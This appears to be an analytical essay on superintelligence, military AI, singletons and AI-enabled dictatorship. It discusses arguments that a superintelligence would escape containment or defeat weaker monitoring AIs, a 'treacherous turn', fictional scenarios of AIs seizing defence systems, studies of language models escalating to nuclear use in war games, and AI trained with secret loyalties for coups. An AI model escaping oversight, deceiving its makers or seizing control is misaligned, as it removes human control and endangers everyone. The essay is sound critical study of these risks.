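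Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should let AI launch a major military operation on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he saw no conflict between this and the contest for AI supremacy, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

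If the two countries kept this promise, people would still decide when to fight, which is an important feature of war today. The promise would not stop either country from building superintelligence or using it to plan a disarming strike that a human then approved. The leaders did not agree on wider rules, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their difference. Their telephone line and unexplained promise are a smaller agreement than the international authority with inspectors and punishments that Baruch proposed eighty years earlier, but both of the leading AI powers accepted it.

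American strategists have not settled on a goal either. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, recommends "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this as advice to spend money now so that the United States can still choose later. Under the strategy, the United States would invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human control, develop ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, overhaul its security institutions, and prepare citizens and firms for disruption.

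The RAND strategy compares seven pure alternatives. Under Dominance, the United States would lead and suppress everyone else, making it a contender for singleton. Under Co-Development, a consortium that includes China would build safe superintelligence. A Moratorium would halt development worldwide under inspection, while under Deterrence the United States would stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes. Preparedness relies on voluntary commitments and recovery from accidents, while Acceleration relies on markets and competition. Continuity of Society, the bleakest alternative, would put some people in fortified settlements after everything else had failed. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks present American policy is mostly Acceleration, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on its brakes.

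RAND says the choice depends on five uncertainties, including whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If one can, and the United States expects to keep its dominance, acting alone may be sensible. If none can, nobody will be able to use AI to dictate terms to the world. A government that does not know the answer can reasonably keep both possibilities open. But China cannot easily tell whether the United States is preserving the option of dominance or preparing to use it. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty when the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs while continuing to test them.

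## A superintelligent machine in command

A government that won the race to superintelligence would still have to control the machine it had built, and Zweibelson expects that it could not. He predicts that people will gradually hand military decisions to machines, until one machine makes all the important ones and nobody can understand its reasons. He calls the outcome a "singleton paradox" because the machine might bring lasting peace or human extinction, and its makers could not know which. "Paradox" is a loose word for this, since the argument is a series of predictions leading to several possible futures and contains no contradiction.

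### How people could lose control of military decisions

Military writers describe command as a loop in which someone observes, decides, acts and starts again. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the companion to his singleton article, Zweibelson (2023) traces how people might move out of that loop. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like slow whale sounds to an advanced computer.

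Today a person is usually *in* the loop. A drone operator decides when to fire, and a bomb-disposal robot goes where its handler steers it. A person *on* the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself. An air-defence system may shoot down rockets automatically but wait for permission to fire at anything as large as an aircraft. Zweibelson expects hypersonic missiles and swarms of drones to leave no time even for supervision, so people will fall *behind* the loop and learn what the machine did only afterwards. If a superintelligence then took over strategy as well, everybody would be *under* the loop, subject to decisions they neither made nor understood.

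That ending could come about without any government wanting it. If machines are better at the job, an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, so each step toward handing over control makes sense by itself. Zweibelson asks whether the people involved understand what the machine is doing and whether they agree to it. Victories make them more willing to rely on it, but as the machine improves they understand it less, so their agreement means less. In 2023 he suggested that people might stop understanding the machines between about 2040 and 2080, and that a superintelligence might take over between 2075 and 2100.

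Militaries have already taken some of the early steps toward putting machines in command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles, and its crews had learned to trust it.

Governments are more careful about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use the bomb. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. Such a promise rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it does little to help a leader who has a few minutes to decide and relies on a machine's summary. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026)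 warns that existing systems could magnify leaders' blind spots, speed up a crisis and overwhelm the people in charge with information. Leaders could therefore lose much of their control even with machines no more capable than today's and no formal change to the chain of command.

### Whether the machine would have to escape

In the next part of the chain, a machine reaches human-level intelligence and soon improves itself far beyond it. Its makers will have built in safeguards, but Zweibelson argues that these would fail, because a better mind could exploit the assumptions and mistakes that designers leave in whatever they design, and because no lesser intelligence could build a prison to hold a greater one. Once the machine escaped, people could not predict what it would do and might not even notice it, just as ants cannot tell whether their colony is in the wild or in a museum.

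The claim about prisons is too strong. A bank vault can hold a burglar who is much cleverer than the welder who made it. Intelligence helps a prisoner only if the prisoner can act on the outside world, most likely through the guards. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, discusses using weaker but trusted AI systems to watch a stronger one, an idea from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worries that the stronger system would win over the weaker ones. That fear is more reasonable, and engineers can at least test for it.

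A machine in command of an army hardly needs to escape, because its makers have already given it weapons. In a fictional scenario near the end of the 2026 article, the leaders of 27 countries swear to their people that only humans will control a new AI defence network. A week later, its operators can no longer access it. The crucial decision was to connect the system to weapons. People could have refused to do so, but they would then have been slower than a rival who made the connection.

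### Eight outcomes and what each would do to war

Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China each close to building a superintelligence that will seek control of the world. The first one built might persuade the other two governments to give up their projects in return for protection. War between states would then end by agreement, much as in Wendt's world state, and the machine would enforce the agreement. But a government that cannot understand the machine cannot tell whether its promise is honest, so it would accept only out of great trust or fear.

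The machine might instead strike its rivals first, with nuclear weapons if necessary, without any human having chosen to go to war. This would be war in the usual sense, and it could be the last one.

A machine loyal to the nation that built it might put that nation's safety above everyone else's. That nation's people would have nothing to fear from war. The rest of the world would be occupied by an empire that no revolt could defeat, so there would be little fighting. But if a second nation had such a machine too, Zweibelson expects a total war in which the winner takes everything and neither population has much say.

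A machine that cared about everybody could settle the disputes that people now fight over and stop anyone who fought anyway. This would end what Zweibelson counts as forty centuries of organized human violence. He adds that the machine might still keep some kind of armed force in case it met intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy.

War would also end if the machine killed everyone. Bostrom calls one route to this a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough. Zweibelson suggests that the machine might see people as competitors for resources, or conclude for reasons we could not understand that humanity should not exist. People might also destroy themselves by resisting it with nuclear or biological weapons. Resistance would make the conflict a war rather than a massacre of people unable to fight back.

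Perhaps the strangest outcome is that the machine would keep people in something like a zoo without their noticing. Governments might still believe they controlled their own weapons. Human war would be over, but generals would go on trying to deter one another with missiles that, unknown to them, could not fire. No observation could count against this possibility, since a perfect illusion looks exactly like the truth, so strategists would have nothing to plan for.

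The machine might also let people go on fighting. It could permit limited wars for its own reasons, or breed and enhance human soldiers for its expansion into space. To the soldiers, war might feel much as it always has. In Clausewitz's terms, it would still serve a policy, but the policy would be the machine's, much as a gladiator's fight served the man who paid for the games.

Finally, governments might form an alliance to ban superintelligent machines and, if necessary, fight whoever built one. This would create a new cause of war, because states would use force to uphold the ban and might attack on suspicion. Zweibelson calls this alliance the most far-fetched outcome, because humanity has never managed to prevent a technology of this kind and AI leaves no radioactive traces for inspectors to find.

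Zweibelson is too gloomy about the record of arms control. In a companion article, he himself credits the peace and antinuclear movements with influencing many countries that could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. Most states have also renounced biological and chemical weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, but the declared stocks of chemical weapons were gone by 2023. Zweibelson has since changed his mind about inspection. In 2026 he wrote that the server farms, advanced chips and electricity that powerful AI needs might be enough for an international body to enforce rules.

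### From "decades if not centuries away" to 2030

In 2023 Zweibelson called much of the panic about robotic overlords irrational and thought that anything able to become a superintelligent singleton was "decades if not centuries away". He relied on Bostrom's estimate that human-level machine intelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. By February 2026 Zweibelson expected AI to exceed human ability within "the next decade or less", and thought that 2027 to 2030 might be the most volatile years people would ever face.

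Zweibelson points to the rapid improvement of language models and draws heavily on essays by people in the industry, including Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Progress during 2026 makes the shorter estimate look more sensible. But that estimate covers two different events, because Zweibelson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as superintelligence, while many people use the term for a machine about as capable as a person across most tasks. Later in the article he separates the two and says that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take less than a year. Recent progress is good evidence that human-level AI is near, but weaker evidence of how quickly superintelligence would follow.

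The 2026 article opens with a story in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027 with the help of stolen technology. Western governments rule that no such system may harm a person of any nationality, and the United States takes control of its companies' machines. Three years of astonishing progress follow. The American machine begs for access to all defence systems, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese attack, and on 27 May 2030 it takes them over. Within twelve hours the Chinese machine concludes that it faces an almost certain threat and attacks. People see no battle, but the two machines destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving humanity with seventeenth-century living conditions and unsure who won.

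The cause of this war is easy to understand, although Zweibelson intends it as an example of war beyond human understanding. The Chinese machine attacks before the American one can use its new strength, which is an instance of Fearon's commitment problem. If anything, the machines are surprisingly bad at strategy. Two superintelligences that could foresee their mutual destruction would have good reason to look for a deal, perhaps by letting each other inspect their programs, and Zweibelson does not explain why they fail to find one.

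The rule against harming people does not save many of them either. Although both machines follow it exactly and the war kills no one directly, most people would starve afterward, because the farms of the seventeenth century fed about half a billion people and the world now has more than eight billion.

### Phantasmal war

Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war". He had used the term in *War Becoming Phantasmal* (2024) for conflict that people might be unable to detect or comprehend. In the 2026 article it mainly means an attack on a society's shared sense of reality rather than on its army. The attacker destroys people's ability to tell what is true, for example by flooding them with convincing fake videos, crashing markets and disabling services without revealing who did it. Zweibelson thinks this could be more devastating than a nuclear attack.

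His clearest example is another fictional scenario, in which China moves to seize Taiwan in 2030 and almost overnight 80 per cent of the Taiwanese no longer wish to resist. The other 20 per cent seem to be people who are too old, ill or poor to use computers much, or who avoid certain social media.

The Taliban set a partial precedent in Afghanistan. Zweibelson describes how they spent years contacting members of the Afghan security forces by telephone, text message and social media, and in person, to talk them out of fighting. In 2021 those forces collapsed faster than Western advisers had expected. A machine could hold such conversations with millions of people at once. But the Taliban's message worked partly because much of it was true. The Americans were leaving, and many Afghan soldiers had not been paid. Persuading frightened people of something true is much easier than making a whole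 population believe whatever the attacker wants.

The term also covers two different dangers. In the opening story, the machines wreck equipment, and the best protection would be spare parts and systems that work without a network. In Taiwan, the attack targets what people believe, and they would need sources of information they had good reason to trust.

A completely successful attack on people's beliefs might not be a war. Clausewitz remarked that a conqueror always loves peace and would gladly enter our country unopposed, so war begins only when a defender resists. If the Taiwanese in the story welcome the Chinese fleet, China has conquered them without a war. Zweibelson prefers the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who thought that all war was deception and that the best general wins without fighting. On either view, a world without wars could still contain many conquered peoples.

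### The last war

The other new term in the 2026 article is "techno-eschatology". Zweibelson takes Rapoport's idea of a war that ends all war and makes technology the cause. He thinks machine ability could begin to climb steeply as soon as 2030. Conflicts might break out during the climb and then never happen again, either because the winner prevented them or because nobody was left who could fight. He wants democracies to build their strategy around this possibility, so that they win the race and survive it.

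Believing that a war would be the last one could help to cause it. Suppose that a state values its present position at 100, and that a nuclear strike would certainly stop its rival's AI project but reduce that value by 60. If the state believes that losing the race would reduce the value by only 20, because it could catch up later, it never expects to gain by striking. If it believes that losing would mean losing everything for ever, it expects to gain by striking as soon as it thinks its chance of losing is above 60 per cent, even though the rival's machine could be the same in both cases.

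Zweibelson sees part of this danger when he writes that AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike for some societies. That is a reason not to teach officers that the next war will be the last, at least while nobody knows whether that is true.

### Problems with the argument

In 2026 Zweibelson wrote about wars between "adversarial singleton entities", each running its own country. He also imagined a machine in Berkeley that detects a rival about to appear in Beijing and moves to eliminate it, whatever the consequences. Neither machine is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because two machines that can fight each other are contenders in a multipolar world.

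What we call the machines affects what follows from Zweibelson's argument, though he could fairly answer that the danger is the same whatever the name. Much of the violence he describes happens before anyone has won, so it is a reason to fear the race but little evidence of what life would be like in a world with one power.

Bostrom also allows for a singleton made up of ordinary people. Zweibelson acknowledges this but argues that a machine is the better candidate, because humans have failed to produce a singleton in forty centuries. He may be right. The table shows which of his outcomes require one power to have already won, and which human rulers could bring about without such a machine.

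| Outcome | Has one power already won? | Could human rulers bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals give up by agreement | No | Yes, by forming a federation |
| First strike | No | Yes |
| Guardian of one nation | Only if no other nation has one | Yes, as an empire |
| Peace for all | Yes | Perhaps, through a world state |
| Extinction | Not necessarily | Yes, through a catastrophic war |
| Captivity that nobody notices | Yes | No |
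| War on the ruler's terms | Yes | Yes, though people could understand the terms |
| Alliance against the machine | No | Yes, as states combine against a strong neighbour |

Of these outcomes, only unnoticed captivity clearly requires a superintelligence. A superintelligence could make some of the others more likely or more extreme, but people have feared or hoped for most of them for centuries.

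Zweibelson calls the outcome unfathomable, yet he ranks the items on his list. He says that the first superintelligence would "likely" move to stop its rivals, and he singles out the alliance as far-fetched. If the outcome is unfathomable, nobody can say that one item is likelier than another, and a list without probabilities does not help a government decide what to prepare for.

His best defence is that people can often foresee a result without foreseeing the steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, for example, can predict losing without being able to predict the moves. Bostrom similarly argues that machines with very different final goals would want some of the same things, such as resources and safety from interference. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the paradox. The beginner can predict the result only because they know the grandmaster is trying to win,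 so we would also have to know something about the machine's aims to predict what it would bring about.

Zweibelson's appeal to strong emergence does not help him here, since people could trace how the machine took command. Knowing this might not help them predict what it would do next, but that shows only that the future would surprise them. Zweibelson himself offers time zones as an example of emergence, because nobody knew that society needed them until steam power had changed the world. Few people predicted them, but they are easy to explain afterwards, because railways could not run to a timetable if every town kept its own time.

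### How AI models behave in simulated wars

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have put existing language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons.

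In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers through crises over allies, resources, the fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime. On each turn, both sides judged the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

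The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's news page, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for signals and threats, which are much less alarming than actual use. Payne reports both figures.

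All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one. GPT-5.2 launched the other two by accident, when it picked a less extreme action and the program raised its choice to the maximum. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had just described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

Threats seldom worked. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing badly. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

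The results of a much larger study are less alarming. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

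Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference cannot come only from the choice of models. Payne's models played a long contest against an opponent, with each side trying to win. Jensen's models answered one question at a time, as an adviser might, with no contest to win. This difference in set-up probably explains much of the gap, so it is hard to say how any of these systems "really" judges nuclear war.

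The answers were not very stable either. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

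Calling the exercise a game can change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch. All nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game about an invented resource called "oranium". Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the winning move, so a launch may show only that the model understood the rules.

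Researchers do not yet know why the models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which reports on their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models may have learned to escalate from Cold War books on strategy, or they may be responding to instructions that reward victory. These causes would call for different remedies.

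None of the games can show how a superintelligence would behave, or what a government would do with a model's advice when real people might die. They do bear on one of Zweibelson's assumptions, that a machine in command would think about war in ways alien to us. Payne found the reverse in current models. They bluffed and reasoned about how to protect their credibility and avoid looking weak, and nearly all of this would be familiar to students of the Cold War. But he found little of the human taboo against using nuclear weapons, which gives some support to Zweibelson's view that a shared human outlook has helped to prevent nuclear war.

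Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also allows that the taboo may have lasted only because no human leader has yet faced the kind of pressure he put on the models.

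## A permanent dictatorship

Most fears about superintelligent machines are that their makers will lose control of them. A machine that obeyed its makers perfectly could also be dangerous, because the people giving it orders might become rulers whom nobody could remove. If they did, wars between states would end, but people would have no way to replace the government or escape it.

### All the eggs in one basket

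Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that may be unsolvable without one, but he warned in 2005 that a singleton might also turn out badly. States go bad too, but if a singleton does, he wrote, "a whole civilization goes bad", because everything depends on it.

He pointed out that a world of many states limits the harm one bad government can do. Its neighbours may invade, as Vietnam did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Its people may leave, as some three million East Germans did before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If it adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, and the technology they develop may eventually reach its people. A better society abroad also gives reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because there would be no other states.

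Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies inside it to reduce this danger. People could then compare policies and perhaps move to a region they preferred. But the variety would last only as long as the central power allowed it, and a worse ruler could later abolish it.

He also argues that refusing to build a singleton may not keep people safe, because one state, or even one person, might use a technological breakthrough to take over the world. A fairer singleton set up beforehand could prevent that. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the main danger is creating a singleton in the first place.

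### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

Totalitarian regimes try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, usually with the help of terror. Caplan wrote about the chance of a permanent totalitarian regime in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In an earlier summary for Econlib (2005), he noted that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly brief. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

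Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Caplan explains the other two cases, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, mainly by succession. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat and ruled until they died, but their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the regimes could have avoided this. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners for the top job, which would have ruled out Mikhail Gorbachev, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

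New leaders softened largely because a freer and richer world existed next to theirs. Senior officials were the most likely to see that world for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did and North Korea does. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk.

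A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stop growing and learning without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that threatens us".

North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan because it suggests that a totalitarian state can survive for a long time without controlling the world. The country has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer South Korea, and power has twice passed from father to son without any real reform. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very risky. However, it has also depended heavily on help from China and, until 1991, the Soviet Union.

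Another difficulty, which Caplan discusses, is that a single world state would have no foreign enemies. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian states divide the world and fight one another for ever. None has to fear comparison with a freer society, and the fighting helps all three keep their subjects fervent. The threat from the steppe may also have helped hold China together. But a ruler can invent enemies at home, as Stalin did in the show trials of the 1930s, so the lack of foreign enemies is probably a small obstacle.

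### Solving the problem of succession

Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public, such as Orwell's telescreen (a television that watches its viewers), would make a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but it failed to detect the secret sceptics inside the party.

Caplan is more worried about technologies that would identify such people or prevent them from emerging. Brain scans might reveal a sceptic who was seeking promotion. New drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A regime might use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party, or take over human reproduction and breed loyal citizens. If medicine could stop ageing, the regime might rarely need a new leader. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if their doctors could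 have kept them in peak condition.

How long a dictatorship lasts depends heavily on succession. If each ruler holds power for about twenty years, a regime that lasts a thousand years needs about fifty handovers. With a one-in-ten chance each time that the new ruler is a reformer who ends the regime, it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving them all. If screening successors reduces that risk to one in a hundred, the regime's chance of survival rises to about 60 per cent.

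Technology can also help a regime's opponents. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise resistance. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful future in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This would make lying riskier for a politician who needs votes, but much less so for a ruler who does not, especially one who controls the AI that people consult.

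Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He called this an unconditional probability, meaning that it reflects everything he knew and does not assume that any particular technology arrives. He admitted that the estimate involves guesswork (Econlib, 2008).

Caplan concluded that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes may be creating a worse one. Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that there was at least a modest chance it would later turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside. In 2008, he dismissed the possibility that a nation might conquer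 the world through a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would let others catch up too soon. This is now the part of his argument most open to doubt.

### How AI could make a ruler permanent

Much depends on what the AI is built to obey. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, distinguishes an AI that follows an impersonal system of values from one that does whatever its operator intends. If the second kind took over the world, people's lives would depend on the operator's character. (Borretti calls the first outcome "The Singleton" and the second "The World State", but both would fit Bostrom's definition.)

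In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how long such rule could last. They assume that machines can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but the machines need not be superintelligent. They argue that people could use such machines to build an institution that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals could be a dictator's or a democracy's.

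The institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. A dead ruler leaves behind speeches and laws, and successors argue about how they apply to new circumstances. An AI that had studied the ruler for years could answer almost any such question on the ruler's behalf. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, a copy of the ruler's brain could answer directly.

Stored information decays, but computers can correct the errors. Suppose each copy of a value in the ruler's instructions has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of losing the original value falls to about 3 in 10,000, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep its copies far enough apart that one earthquake or bomb could not destroy them all.

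The institution would also need loyal servants. Past rulers had to rely on people with desires of their own, and many fell because their soldiers launched a coup or stood aside during one. An army and police force of obedient machines would remove that danger. Rebels might still fight the machines, but a ruler who controlled most of the economy could build far more of them than there were rebels and watch anyone who might become a threat.

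Machines would also make rulers less dependent on everybody else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what workers want. It would not even have to bargain with the rich, as European kings had to. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that humanity as a whole will lose influence to machines, but the same loss of bargaining power would help a dictator.

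Finally, there would be no succession, because the machines could go on applying the same instructions even if the ruler died. This may matter more than curing old age. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That is surprisingly little given Caplan's remark about Stalin and Mao, but most dictators are less secure than those two were, and a longer life does little to help a ruler whose generals are about to overthrow him.

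### What could still go wrong for the ruler

The machines' values might change as they learned. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting a freshly restored copy of the original AI before important decisions, or taking a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different experience. But a vote would correct only for random changes. If experience changed every AI's values in the same direction, the majority would change too. A very cautious institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that might lead to such a change, or stop technological progress altogether.

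Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a civilisation could store values and defend a dominant institution, and somewhat less confident that it could prevent drift. They are especially confident that it could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. They give at least a 20 per cent chance that stability for trillions of years is feasible, and they think it is more likely than not. Borretti is more sceptical about such long periods and mocks the assumption that a superintelligence would be clever enough to prevent any drift. Even a dictatorship that lasted only a few centuries would be bad for the people living under it.

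Finnveden and colleagues describe what somebody could build and say little about whether anybody will. They also assume a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The dictator would first have to win uncontested power and survive the early years, when human officers and engineers could still interfere. But the dictator would not need the whole system at once, because a government that was secure for a few decades could use that time to extend its security to a few centuries.

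Having a permanent ruler differs slightly from lock-in, in which values or institutions become so stable that they last indefinitely. *What is lock-in?* cites Riedel's definition of lock-in as a singleton run by artificial general intelligence whose values do not change. An ageless dictator who kept changing his mind would be permanent without locking in any values. His subjects could hope that he would improve, which they could not do under machines that enforced a dead ruler's wishes. Lock-in can also protect things people want to keep. For example, a world constitution could permanently forbid slavery while leaving most other questions to voters.

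### How likely a small group is to take control

Power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent. AI could change this quickly if a few people gained control of a large part of the world's labour and weapons.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize a country. Leaders could insist on AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that others believe are neutral. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. In a post introducing the report, Davidson and colleagues (2025) add that the best strategy for someone who wants to rule the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

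*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published under the pseudonym nonplus in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most detailed recent estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem. If there is only an even chance that both assumptions hold, the chance of disaster by this route falls to about 12 per cent, not counting the dangers if either assumption fails.

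Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the 23 per cent. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, because the company's own government could notice the danger and has the means to stop the company.

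Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might still overpower its government. The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, that gap could become a vast difference in ability. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's systems for protection against those same systems. If the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop new weapons.

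Cotra and nonplus differ mainly about timing. A government can arrest executives and seize data centres, but only while its own officials and machines will carry out the order. If it notices early, nonplus is probably right that it will win. If the change takes a few weeks and the government already relies on the company's AI, Cotra's fear is more plausible. Linch, a reader, replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise the companies, in part or in full, and that this would concentrate power in another way. This objection fits the 2026 estimate well, since a government that can stop a company may also be able to use it.

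| Estimate | What would happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Econlib, quoting Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand | 5% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment | About 23% |
| nonplus | The same, through company leaders alone | About 8% |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Present trends lead by default to stable autocracy | Over 50% |

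The figures are for different events, so they do not directly contradict one another. Twenty-four people who controlled the future might be rivals running separate empires, which would not be a singleton. They might also rule mildly, which Caplan's estimate excludes.

All of these estimates rest heavily on personal judgement. By its author's account, the 23 per cent figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The post that gives more than 50 per cent uses a simulation, but its author expects parts of it to be wrong. Few people study the question. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names only three groups, including Forethought, that do most of the research, so agreement among these researchers would not be strong evidence. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the numbers,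 because people outside the field can judge the reason for it, which is that a government has armed forces and a company does not.

### One AI or many

The obvious protection is to keep any single AI or owner from getting ahead. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) prefers a world in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AI to one that relies on a single superintelligence built by the most trustworthy people. He expects accidents and malicious use, as with earlier technologies, but thinks that billions of people with capable tools would be hard to oppress. He argues that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, whereas more than a century of history shows what happens when too few people hold too much power. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single AI.

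History supports Naam on tyranny, but less clearly on singletons. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all ruled in a world of many powers. The other powers did not save their victims, but other countries could defeat Hitler, and Soviet officials could see a better life abroad. Plural societies have also usually had one government that kept the peace among their citizens. A world republic could in principle do the same while its people used thousands of different AI systems. A dictator could also own thousands of AI systems, so the number of systems is a poor guide to how many people hold power.

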